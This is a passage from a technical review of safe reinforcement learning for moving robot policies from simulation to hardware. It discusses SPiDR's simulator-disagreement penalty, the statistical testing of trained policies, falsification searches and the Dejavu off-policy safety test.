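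Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted future cost on the real system from state $s$. Suppose a run takes its first $k$ steps in a simulator with parameter value $\xi$ and the rest on the real system. Its expected cost equals the real cost when $k=0$ and approaches the simulated cost as $k$ grows.

Raising $k$ by one changes only one transition. The robot's state and action are the same, but the simulator now determines the next state. Everything afterwards still happens on the real system. The expected cost therefore changes by $\gamma^{k+1}$ times the difference in the average of $V$ between the real and simulated next states.

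That difference depends on the distance between the next states and on how fast $V$ changes with distance. The *Wasserstein distance* $W_\xi(s,a)$ measures the former. If each system has only one possible next state, $W_\xi$ is the distance between those two states. If the next states are random, it is the average distance under the pairing of real and simulated outcomes that makes this average smallest. Let $L$ be the most that $V$ can change per unit of distance. Swapping one transition then changes the expected cost by at most $\gamma^{k+1}L\,W_\xi(s_k,a_k)$. Adding up the swaps gives a bound for each simulator, and averaging over the randomization distribution gives

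$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\big[C_\xi(\pi)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t}\,\gamma L\,W_\xi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the states and actions in the last sum come from the simulator.

Suppose $L$ is 50 charged steps per unit of distance, the average mismatch is 0.0002 per step, and the walking robot's episodes last 1,000 steps without discounting. The last term is then 10, so if the average simulated cost is 15, the real cost is at most 25.

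This bound does not need the coverage assumption. The real system may differ from every simulator in the range, as long as the last term includes the difference. The bound also doesn't require the policy to meet the budget at every parameter value. In the five-floor example, the average cost is 25, but the cost on the slipperiest floor is 85. If that floor is the real one, four of the five simulators have the wrong friction, and the mismatch term must be at least 60 to cover the difference between the two costs. The policy would then fail a test that included this term.

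Since the mismatch term is a sum over steps, training can charge it step by step. As and colleagues take the largest mismatch over the range, because nobody knows which simulators are most wrong:

$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma L\max_{\xi\in\Xi}W_\xi(s,a).$$

Under SPiDR's safety theorem, if a policy's average penalized cost in simulation is at most $d$, its real cost is also at most $d$. The published formula multiplies the penalty by an extra $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. Applying the penalty at every step already accounts for that factor, so the published version is more cautious than the bound requires, and the theorem still holds.

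### Replacing the mismatch with disagreement

Calculating this penalty would take data from the real system, since both $L$ and $W_\xi$ depend on its dynamics. SPiDR therefore uses a substitute that needs only simulators. It asks $n$ simulators with different parameters for the next state $s_i$ after the same state and action, and adds up the variances of the state's components:

$$\upsilon(s,a)=\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}\big(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}\big).$$

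The penalized cost is $c(s,a)+\lambda\,\upsilon(s,a)$. Here $\lambda$ is a fixed weight chosen by the engineer, not the Lagrange multiplier written as $\lambda$ in earlier sections. On their conference poster, As and colleagues call ensemble disagreement "a good heuristic" for the penalty.

Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a parameter value for each parallel simulator that will run the policy, as in ordinary domain randomization. For each of these, also draw $n$ comparison simulators.
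2. Let the policy choose an action. The running simulator computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
3. Give the same state and action to the comparison simulators and record their next states.
4. Compute $\upsilon$ from those next states, and store $c+\lambda\upsilon$ in place of the cost.
5. Discard the comparison states and continue from the running simulator's next state.
6. Pass the stored data to any solver for constrained problems, with the original budget $d$.

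SPiDR differs from ordinary domain randomization only in how it collects data, and uses the same critics and policy update. Like SPiDR, Mankowitz and colleagues' method computes next states in several simulators, but it needs a critic that learns from the worst of them.

In the leaning robot example, the penalty discourages large commands. The robot's next lean is $1.5x+bu$, so if the motor strength $b$ is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, the variance of the next lean is about $0.0133u^2$. A command of 2 therefore incurs four times the penalty of a command of 1, and a command of 0 incurs no penalty. When As and colleagues mapped the penalty for a simulated pole on a cart, they found a similar pattern. The penalty generally grew with the size of the action, and for any nonzero action it peaked when the pole was nearly upright, where small differences soon lead to very different motions. Reducing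 the budget does not separate such states from easier ones.

The formula adds variances of quantities with different units, so expressing a position in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution by a million. A $\lambda$ that suits one robot therefore doesn't carry over to another. If the simulators have random transitions, $\upsilon$ also includes the variance from that randomness, so it is positive even when all the simulators agree, as in As and colleagues' three-state counterexample.

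The extra simulation adds little training time on a graphics processor. On three walking and running tasks, As and colleagues varied $n$ from 1 to 128. With eight or more comparison simulators, the policies met the budget on all three tasks. For $n$ up to 32, training took only marginally longer than ordinary randomization. They also trained a policy to balance a pole from small greyscale images alone, while the penalty used the exact state from the simulator. The policy met its budget, and training took about 33 minutes instead of 30.

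### Results on a race car and a walking robot

As and colleagues trained policies for their race car and the Unitree Go1 entirely in simulation, repeating the training with five random seeds. They then ran five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the Go1. On the Go1, every policy received the same sequences of speed and turning commands.

On both machines, ordinary domain randomization met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on the hardware, while SPiDR met the budget in simulation and on the hardware. The pattern on the Go1 was the same when As and colleagues switched to PPO, a different learning algorithm, so the result is less likely to reflect slack that one algorithm happens to leave under the budget.

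On the Go1, policies trained with Queeney and Benosman's RAMU followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. This result counts less against RAMU than it seems to, because RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings. As and colleagues think the lack of domain randomization is the main reason for its falls. They note that RAMU could in principle be combined with randomization, but did not test this.

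As and colleagues also tried constraint tightening on the real car, with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both led to a lower real cost than the original budget did, but neither brought it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the solver never found a policy that satisfied the constraint even in simulation. This shows that a zero budget is hard to train for, but not whether a policy with no simulated cost would have been safe on the real track. They also tested only two tightened budgets on the car, compared with four nonzero penalty weights, from 45 to 65, for SPiDR. A budget between 0 and 7.5, or a solver better suited to small budgets, might have worked.

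In simulation, SPiDR stayed within the budget on all six tasks with altered test physics, including the race car task, where both RAMU and ordinary randomization exceeded it.

### When simulators share an error

The safety theorem assumes that the penalty $\lambda\upsilon$, which the algorithm computes without any real data, is at least as large as the true mismatch.

As and colleagues prove a second theorem about this. Its assumptions concern the *mixture* of simulators, meaning the distribution of next states that results from drawing a parameter value at random and simulating one step. Let $\varepsilon$ be an upper limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the mixture, for both the real system and every simulator in the range. Let $m$ be the smallest average distance, in any state, between the comparison simulators' next states and their mean. With high probability,

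$$\max_{\xi\in\Xi}W_\xi(s,a)\;\le\;\frac{2}{m}\,\upsilon(s,a)+B\,\varepsilon+\big(\text{terms that shrink as } n \text{ grows}\big),$$

where $B$ depends mainly on the size of the state space.

The algorithm uses only the first term on the right, leaving out the $\varepsilon$ term, which As and colleagues call irreducible model mismatch. A large enough $\lambda$ can cover this term, because $\upsilon$ is never below $m^2$ under these assumptions, but calculating how large $\lambda$ must be requires knowing $\varepsilon$. The $\varepsilon$ term is also the same in every state, so covering it brings back some of the uniform caution that SPiDR was supposed to avoid.

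The closeness assumption fails for some of the errors that matter most. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if the real system can reach a next state that the mixture never produces. This can happen when a motor responds late or a tire slides and no simulator models that behavior. In defense of the assumption, As and colleagues point out that engineers choose the range using knowledge of the real machine, and that policies from modern simulators have often worked on real robots without further training. But that record is evidence about task performance, and a robot can stay upright while far exceeding its cost budget.

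The assumption of a minimum spread is also doubtful. As and colleagues argue that it is mild because real systems have noise in their motion and sensors, but the spread in the formula comes from the simulators. Deterministic simulators disagree only where the randomized parameters affect the motion. When the leaning robot receives no command, the simulators predict the same next lean for every motor strength, so the spread is zero.

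Suppose that the real lean grows by a factor of 1.7 per step, while every simulator uses 1.5. With no command, the simulators agree exactly and are all wrong by $0.2x$. The penalty can then favour the wrong policy. With motor strengths from 0.8 to 1.2, a budget of 4/3 and a penalty weight of 10, the average penalized cost is 1.327 for a gain of 1.25 and 1.341 for a gain of 1.5. Training therefore accepts the lower gain and rejects the higher one, whose stronger commands cause more disagreement. On a real robot with a motor strength of 0.8, the cost is 1.96 for the lower gain, which is over the budget, and exactly 4/3 for the higher one. This happens only for penalty weights between about 9.7 and 10.3, since training accepts both gains at smaller weights and rejects both at larger ones. But it shows that penalizing disagreement about motor strength is no substitute for accounting for uncertainty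 in the growth factor.

None of the race car's training simulators included tire forces, so they all shared the same error. Widening the throttle range did not make ordinary randomization safe, but SPiDR met the budget both in the more realistic simulator and on the track. This is plausibly because differences in throttle response matter most when the car accelerates hard, so the penalty led to slower driving, and a slower car slides less. As and colleagues describe SPiDR's policies as slower and say that this kept them from overshooting the target. The simulators disagreed strongly in the situations where tire forces mattered, although none of them modeled those forces. Whether simulators for another robot would also disagree where their missing physics matters depends on luck or on careful choice of the randomized parameters.

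The bound also requires $V$ to change gradually with the state, but the Go1's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint enters the outer quarter of its range. $V$ can jump there too, in which case no finite $L$ exists. Letting the cost rise smoothly over the last few degrees before the limit could avoid this problem. The terms that shrink with $n$ become small only once $n$ is large compared with the number of possible states, so only the experiments, not the theorem, support using eight comparison simulators.

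The strongest answer to these doubts from As and colleagues is a comparison, for each of the six simulated tasks, of the average penalty $\lambda\upsilon$ with the difference between a policy's cost in the test environment and its cost in training. The penalty was larger in every task, but for the walking humanoid the margin was so small that a slightly worse simulator could have reversed the result.

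This comparison addresses the right quantity, because a policy is safe if its total penalty covers its total error, even if the penalty is too small in some states. It shows that disagreement between simulators can stand in for an error that some of them share, since in five of the tasks the tests varied parameters that training had left fixed. However, it is not independent of the finding that SPiDR met all six budgets, because if the penalized cost is within budget and the penalty exceeds the error, the test cost must also be within budget. Nobody can make the same comparison for a real robot before running it.

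### Choosing the penalty weight

Because $\lambda$ stands in for several unknown constants, As and colleagues recommend setting it by experiment:

1. Measure the typical size of $\upsilon$ during training in simulation.
2. Choose a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost.
3. Train policies with different weights from this range. Run the one with the largest weight on the real system first, then move to smaller weights until the real cost closely matches the budget.

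This procedure uses real trials, but As and colleagues argue that it can still meet the goal of being safe on first contact if the first weight is large enough, and that the later trials then serve only to recover reward. They expect engineers to choose the first weight from what they know about the simulator's accuracy.

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the guarantee depend on a judgement that no simulation can check. An engineer who underestimates the mismatch will discover it through a violation on the real robot. The later trials are also risky, because each smaller weight produces a different policy, and trying to match the budget closely removes the slack that protected the earlier trials.

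A small number of trials also gives only a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose the walking robot averages 23 charged steps over ten trials, with a standard deviation of 14. That average is within the budget of 25, but the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 31. If the engineer stops lowering the weight at this point, the true average could well be over budget. A more careful rule would be to stop while the upper limit is still below 25, at some loss of reward.

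The right weight varies too much between tasks for engineers to copy it from published results. On the real race car, a weight of 45 kept the cost within budget and still gave good performance. On a simulated pole-balancing task, 0.6 was enough for every motor-range width that As and colleagues tried, although it reduced the reward somewhat.

Tangri and Calliess tested SPiDR on three simulated tasks: running under a speed limit, reaching a goal among hazards and crossing an icy grid. They deliberately made the training simulators too optimistic. SPiDR stayed safe in all three tasks over 20 random seeds, but its penalty was tuned separately for each target environment, and it earned less reward than their own method. They also object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the particular policy it produces, so an engineer with a finished policy still doesn't know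 whether the guarantee's assumptions held for that robot.

### The price of wide ranges

Widening the randomization range makes the real system more likely to lie inside it, but under SPiDR it also enlarges the penalty. For the leaning robot, doubling the width of the motor range quadruples the variance of the next lean, and therefore the penalty, for the same command. If $\lambda$ stays the same, a wide range can mean that only a policy that barely acts stays within budget. The safety theorem assumes that some policy satisfies the penalized constraint. If none does, As and colleagues recommend improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

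Han and Feng compared SPiDR with ordinary randomization on wider ranges than its designers, As and colleagues, had used. On the navigation task from Safety Gym, the designers had kept the robot's mass fixed in training and raised it by at most 5% in tests. Han and Feng varied it from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value in training and up to twice its normal value in tests. In their other task, an automated car had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic without following too closely.

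| Task | Cost budget | Ordinary randomization, cost | SPiDR, cost | Ordinary randomization, reward | SPiDR, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 10 | 35.9 | 11.2 | 83 | 43 |
| Driving | 20 | 21.6 | 18.5 | 405 | 280 |

SPiDR cut the navigation cost by more than two thirds but ended slightly over budget. The excess of 1.2 is smaller than the reported spread of 1.65, so it is weak evidence that SPiDR broke the budget. The evidence that it lost reward is clearer. Han and Feng report that SPiDR's policy sometimes stopped the agent completely to avoid further cost, and they attribute this caution to combining an explicit penalty with a large randomization range. On the Go1, SPiDR kept about as much reward as ordinary randomization, which suggests that the penalty works best when engineers know the machine well enough to keep the ranges modest.

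One way to recover the lost reward is to let the cautious policy keep learning in the target environment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) does this with initial policies trained using SPiDR. In its simulated transfer tasks, the policies reached nearly the best possible reward and stayed within their constraints while they learned.

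## Testing a trained policy before it is deployed

After training ends, an engineer can test the frozen policy across the parameter range, whatever method produced it. The result applies only to that policy, because any further training update would change it.

### Grids and random draws

The most direct test is to run the policy at every point on a grid of parameter values. Five values for each of ten parameters make $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, settings. With 50 episodes of 1,000 steps at each setting, the test takes about 490 billion simulation steps. At the speed As and colleagues reported for training, that is roughly 100 days on one graphics card, and an eleventh parameter would raise it to 500 days. A grid is still practical for one or two parameters. For example, testing every combination of twenty friction values and twenty loads takes about six minutes.

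Random draws avoid this growth. The engineer draws settings of $\xi$ from the distribution $\mu$, measures the policy's expected cost at each one, and rejects the policy if any of these costs is over budget. Suppose the policy is over budget on a share $p$ of the distribution. Each draw then misses the bad settings with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^N$. If $p$ is 5% or more, the probability that 90 draws all miss is at most

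$$0.95^{90}\approx 0.0099.$$

A policy that violates the budget on at least 5% of the parameter distribution has less than a 1% chance of meeting it on all 90 independent draws. If a policy does meet the budget on all 90, the engineer can state with 99% confidence that it violates the budget on less than 5% of the distribution. The 99% describes how reliably the test rejects bad policies. The probability that a policy that passed is good also depends on how often training produces bad ones.

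Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, give the general rule. To rule out a violating share of $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\eta$, the number of draws must satisfy

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\eta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At 99% confidence, ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 459 draws, and ruling out 0.1% takes 4,603. The number of draws needed doesn't depend on the number of parameters. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for a broader class of problems, in which the number of states doesn't matter either. The approach predates modern reinforcement learning. *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (2008) credits early sample-size bounds to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene and to Khargonekar and Tikku, and describes the approach as a way to avoid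 worst-case calculations that are NP-hard and often too conservative.

The test needs few draws because it checks a chance constraint rather than a worst-case one. For example, if friction is uniform between 0.4 and 1.0, a policy that exceeds the budget whenever friction is below 0.41 fails on 1.7% of the range but still passes the 90-draw test 22% of the time. As with any chance constraint, the result applies to the distribution $\mu$, not to a particular robot on a particular floor.

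### Fresh draws and accurate costs

The calculation assumes that the draws had no influence on the policy. If training used the same 90 settings, the policy may have learned to handle those in particular, and passing would be little evidence that it is safe in others. Choosing among policies causes a similar problem. An engineer who tests ten bad policies, each on 90 fresh draws, has up to a 9.5% chance that at least one passes. To limit that chance to 1%, the engineer would need to test each policy at 99.9% confidence, which takes 135 draws.

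The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows the expected cost at each draw, but in practice the engineer estimates it from a limited number of episodes. Suppose that at 5% of settings the robot has rare, costly falls that put its expected cost over budget, but a batch of 50 episodes contains no falls 60% of the time, as in the earlier example of a test at the edge of a range. This policy then passes the 90-draw test 17% of the time with 50 episodes per draw, compared with 1% if the expected costs were known.

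Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, extend the bound to cases where the policy's performance in each environment is only estimated. They divide their sampled environments into a training set and a verification set, and compute a cautious limit on the policy's performance in each verification environment. Each limit has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. To allow for a few wrong limits, the theorem counts a small number of the environments as failures. With 300 verification environments and 99% confidence, the bound on the share of environments where the policy violates the constraint is 2.7%, compared with about 1.5% if the performance in each environment were known exactly.

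In one test, a drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles in varying weather. The method guaranteed a success probability of at least 0.710 in all but 2.7% of conditions, and the true share of conditions below 0.710 was about 0.3%. The estimates took up to a million simulated flights per environment, in a model with 4,096 states. The theorem also works with limits from other statistical methods, so it could apply to a walking robot, but those limits would still take a lot of computation if falls were rare.

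Akella, Ahmadi and Ames avoid the estimation problem by running one episode at each draw and judging that episode alone. If 90 such episodes all stay within 25 charged steps, then with 99% confidence fewer than 5% of episodes go over. This requirement differs from a budget on expected cost. A policy that averages 20 charged steps may fail because some of its episodes reach 30. A policy that passes could still average almost 74 if the episodes that go over each have 1,000 charged steps.

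### Searching for failures

A coarse grid or a few hundred random draws will probably miss a rare, dangerous combination of parameters. A deliberate search can find it much faster if the constraint cost rises steadily as the parameters approach that combination.

*Falsification* is the search for a case in which a system breaks its safety requirement. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from looking for the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A simple form of falsification is the cross-entropy method:

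1. Draw 200 parameter settings and estimate the policy's cost at each.
2. Keep the 20 settings with the highest costs.
3. Fit a new sampling distribution to those 20 and draw 200 settings from it.
4. Repeat until the costs stop rising, then run the worst setting again with fresh episodes.

The fresh episodes are necessary because the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) describes earlier work that used this method or Bayesian optimization to find failures and add them to training. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a fast statistical model to the simulations run so far and uses it to predict where failures occur, which suits slow simulators.

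If the simulator is differentiable, the engineer can instead calculate how the result changes with each parameter and move the parameters in the harmful direction. *Gradient based adversarial domain randomization* (Koning, 2024) used this method to find pendulum masses and lengths that lowered the policy's reward. Gradients through a long simulation tend to explode or vanish, while a very short simulation gives the wrong direction. Koning therefore simulated a limited number of steps and predicted the remaining reward with a learned value function that also received the mass and length. Training on the parameters found this way improved the worst-case reward. For a cost that jumps from 0 to 1, like the Go1's, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the engineer would have to use a smoothed version of the cost for the search.

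According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), falsification is easier than verification and needs fewer assumptions because the search doesn't have to be exhaustive. For the same reason, it can't prove safety. If a leg resonates with the robot's stride only in a narrow band of joint stiffness, a search that follows rising costs may never enter that band. A search that finds no failures also can't provide a percentage like the one from random draws, because it doesn't sample independently from $\mu$. An engineer can sensibly search first, retrain on the failures, and then run the random test on the final policy with new draws.

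### Why a pass in simulation is not enough

Grids, random draws and searches all certify the policy only for the simulator. If the simulator models only rigid floors, even ten thousand draws can't show how the policy will behave on a soft one. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) makes the same point about domain randomization, which assumes that the equations containing the varied parameters are correct.

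A more accurate simulator doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained policies for the four-legged ANYmal D inside neural networks that predict the robot's motion, then tested them in a separate physics model. Eighteen fine-tuned copies of a published network all predicted that model's physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead. Policies trained in the original walked, but those trained in 13 of the 18 copies failed. Singh did not test the policies on a real robot, so the result shows a gap between two simulators, but there is little reason to expect prediction error to be a better guide to performance on hardware.

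One way to relate a simulated test to real behaviour is to measure the simulator's error on hardware first. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, modelled a four-legged robot as a point that drives forward and turns. They compared a tenth of a second of real motion with the model's prediction at randomly chosen states and commands, and recorded the largest error. By the same calculation as before, 90 comparisons give 99% confidence that a new one will stay within that error at least 95% of the time. They then added random disturbances of up to that size to the simulation and tested their controllers there. Controllers that passed also worked on the robot without further tuning.

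The measured error limit holds with 95% probability at each step, so about 30 of the 600 steps in a one-minute run could exceed it. The simulated disturbances are also independent from step to step, whereas a weak leg would pull the real robot the same way at every step. The hardware results are encouraging, but the calculation doesn't give the probability that a whole run on the real robot is safe.

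### Testing on real data from a safe policy

Dejavu, a method Tangri and Calliess introduced in November 2026, tests a policy against the real system without running it there. It applies when an engineer has trained a *candidate* policy in simulation to replace a safe policy already in use, the *incumbent*. The test uses only recordings of the incumbent.

This is possible because both policies choose their actions at random, with known probabilities. Suppose that in some situation the incumbent swings a leg wide 10% of the time, which costs 1, and the candidate would do so 20% of the time. In 1,000 recordings of the incumbent there will be about 100 wide swings. Counting each one twice gives an average cost of 0.2, the candidate's expected cost. This is *importance weighting*. Over several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios so far:

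$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi')=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\rho_t\,c_t\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\prod_{i=0}^{t}\frac{\pi'(a_i\mid s_i)}{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the incumbent and $\pi'$ the candidate. The probability of any recorded run also depends on the real physics, but the physics is the same for both policies and cancels from the ratio. The estimate therefore needs no model of the robot, and an inaccurate simulator can't bias it.

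Each weight is a product of per-step ratios, so it can become very large. If the ratio is 1.01 at every step, the weight reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, and a single recording could dominate the average. Tangri and Calliess cap the product at $e$, about 2.7, which keeps each recording's weighted cost within known limits. The proof assumes that the product never reaches the cap, and if it does, the test underestimates the candidate's cost.

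### A bound that allows repeated checks

Dejavu's test remains valid however often an engineer checks the results, so the engineer can stop collecting expensive real recordings as soon as the evidence is good enough. An ordinary confidence limit doesn't allow this, because repeated checking eventually produces a pass by chance.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is over budget. First, divide every weighted cost by its largest possible value, so that a recording gives a number $Y$ between 0 and 1, and scale the budget in the same way to give $m$. Starting with a capital of 1, the test picks a stake $\lambda$ before each recording, using only earlier ones, and updates the capital:

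$$K_n=K_{n-1}\big(1+\lambda_n(m-Y_n)\big).$$

With $m=0.1$ and a stake of 0.5, a recording with zero cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and one with $Y=0.5$ multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is over budget, the bets are unfavourable on average and the expected capital never rises above 1. By *Ville's inequality*, the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The candidate passes when the capital reaches this threshold, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.05$. Because the inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching the threshold, the engineer may check the capital after each recording. Repeating the calculation for other values of $m$ gives an upper bound on the candidate's cost.

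### Dividing the allowed error among updates

Dejavu limits the total probability of wrongly passing a candidate to $\alpha$ across all tests. A fixed 5% chance of error per candidate would not achieve this, because the bound on the total error would reach 100% after 20 tests. Dejavu therefore divides $\alpha$ into portions of $\alpha/2$, $\alpha/6$, $\alpha/12$, $\alpha/20$ and so on, which never add up to more than $\alpha$. Each new incumbent gets the next portion. Dejavu assigns part of it to the first candidate that might replace the incumbent and reserves the rest for later candidates in case the first fails. Later candidates can reuse the same recordings because the method fixes every candidate's share before collecting any.

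When a candidate passes, its share of the allowed error goes to the next test. This is valid because passing a safe candidate uses none of the allowed error. If the candidate was unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later mistakes don't count again. During a long run of passes, each test's share settles at about $0.65\alpha$ instead of shrinking to zero.

Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying a policy that is over budget is at most $\alpha$ plus the probability that the first incumbent was unsafe. In their experiments, these two terms were 7.5% and 2.5%, which bounds the probability at 10% over an unlimited series of updates.

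### Results on three benchmarks

The experiments used the three tasks on which Tangri and Calliess also tested SPiDR. In the running task, the safety cost increases by 1 for each step in which the robot exceeds 3.21 m/s. In the navigation task, it increases by 1 for each step in which the robot is in one of 16 hazard regions. In the third task, a four-by-four frozen lake, it increases by 1 for each visit to an icy tile. A second simulator stood in for the real system. Each task had 20 training runs.

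| Task | Cost limit | How the target differed from the training simulator | Target steps used, average | Average capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, mass up to 10% lower, damping up to 20% lower | 9.57 million | 0.80 |
| Navigation | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, mass 10% lower to 5% higher, damping 10–35% lower, commands one step late | 8.65 million | 0.92 |
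| Icy lake | 1.4 | Success rate of 30–40% instead of 50% | 0.80 million | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its 10% allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of these, *high-confidence policy improvement*, is an older test that fixes its amount of data in advance. It hardly improved on the first policy. Constrained policy optimization, which trained directly on the target system, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

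The experiments can't confirm a 10% guarantee very precisely. Even 20 runs without an unsafe policy would only show, with 95% confidence, that the probability of producing one is below about 14%. Support for the guarantee therefore has to come mostly from the proof, but its assumption that the product of ratios never reaches the cap did not hold. If it had, the average capped weight would be exactly 1, but it was lower on every task.

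Tangri and Calliess give a formula for how far this could lower the estimated cost. If the running task's average of 0.80 applied at every step, the estimate could be too low by as much as 20, four times the cost limit. An error that large is unlikely for a mostly safe policy, because the missing weight would have to fall entirely on steps that had a cost. Separate tests of each deployed policy also did not show excessive violations, but the proof as stated does not cover these runs.

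### What Dejavu requires

Dejavu requires a safe policy to start from. An engineer can establish that policy's safety from how it was built or by running it on the real system. In the running task, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation to a limit of 0.5 instead of 5, then certified it with 256 runs on the target. The first of those runs had no statistical protection. The initial deployment on a new robot with no existing policy therefore still depends on the simulator and a safety margin.

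The candidate also has to stay close to the incumbent. Suppose one motor command is normally distributed, and the candidate's mean differs from the incumbent's by 4.5% of a standard deviation at every step. Over 1,000 steps, about 8% of recordings would end with weights above the cap, and capping them would remove almost 30% of the total weight. Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize differences from the incumbent during training. A large change of gait would require many small updates, each tested separately.

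Each test needs a lot of data. With the settings for the running task, the first candidate needs at least 427 recordings of 1,000 steps to pass, even if the policy incurs no cost in any of them. If its expected cost is half the limit, it needs about 850 or more recordings on average. This task used 9.57 million steps, which would take a robot running continuously at 50 steps a second 53 hours. A poor simulator increases the amount of data needed by producing candidates that pass slowly or not at all, but it doesn't make a wrong pass more likely.

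The recordings must also be independent of the candidate and of one another, and the real system's dynamics must not change. If an engineer studies why a candidate failed, adjusts the training and tests the next candidate on the same recordings, the recordings are no longer independent of that candidate. Wear in the motors or a newly polished floor changes the dynamics. Tangri and Calliess list changing dynamics, and systems that run continuously without resets, as problems for future work.

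### What a guarantee is attached to

SPiDR's guarantee covers a training procedure rather than a particular finished policy. The guarantee in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* does too. Its training phase samples many constrained problems so that, with high probability, any new problem from the same distribution is close to one of them. For a failure probability of 5%, it starts with about 3,600 samples. Such guarantees have the advantage of being available before anyone has used the real system.

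Dejavu's guarantee, in contrast, covers one policy on one system. It needs no assumption about the simulator, but the evidence has to come from that system. A test on one warehouse robot doesn't certify the same policy on another robot with weaker motors. The 90-draw test also applies to a particular policy, but it runs in the simulator, so it supports conclusions about hardware only if the coverage assumption holds.

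Another 2026 result transfers a guarantee from a simplified model to a more complete one by accounting for a specific, known difference between them. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study systems in which some *inner* states drive the *outer* ones but not the reverse, as a drone's tilt drives its position. The policy trains in a model where the drone takes on any commanded tilt instantly. In the full system, a separate controller has to follow those commands and lags behind. If the policy stays in the safe region with probability at least $1-\delta$ in the simple model, then in the full one it does so with probability at least

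$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta D).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, $\alpha$ is the fraction of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is the error added per unit of change in the command. $D$ limits the total change in commands, and $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's next position and speed. In a simulated test with 100 starting points per controller setting, the drone left the safe region only when the controller was slow and weakly damped, with a natural frequency of at most 5 radians per second and a damping ratio of at most 0.6. This supports the predicted link between tracking and safety, but Rabiei and colleagues did not compare the failure rates with the numerical bound. The theorem assumes that the simple model is exactly right whenever the tilt is right, so it covers a lagging controller but not an error in the drone's mass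 or an unmodelled gust of wind.
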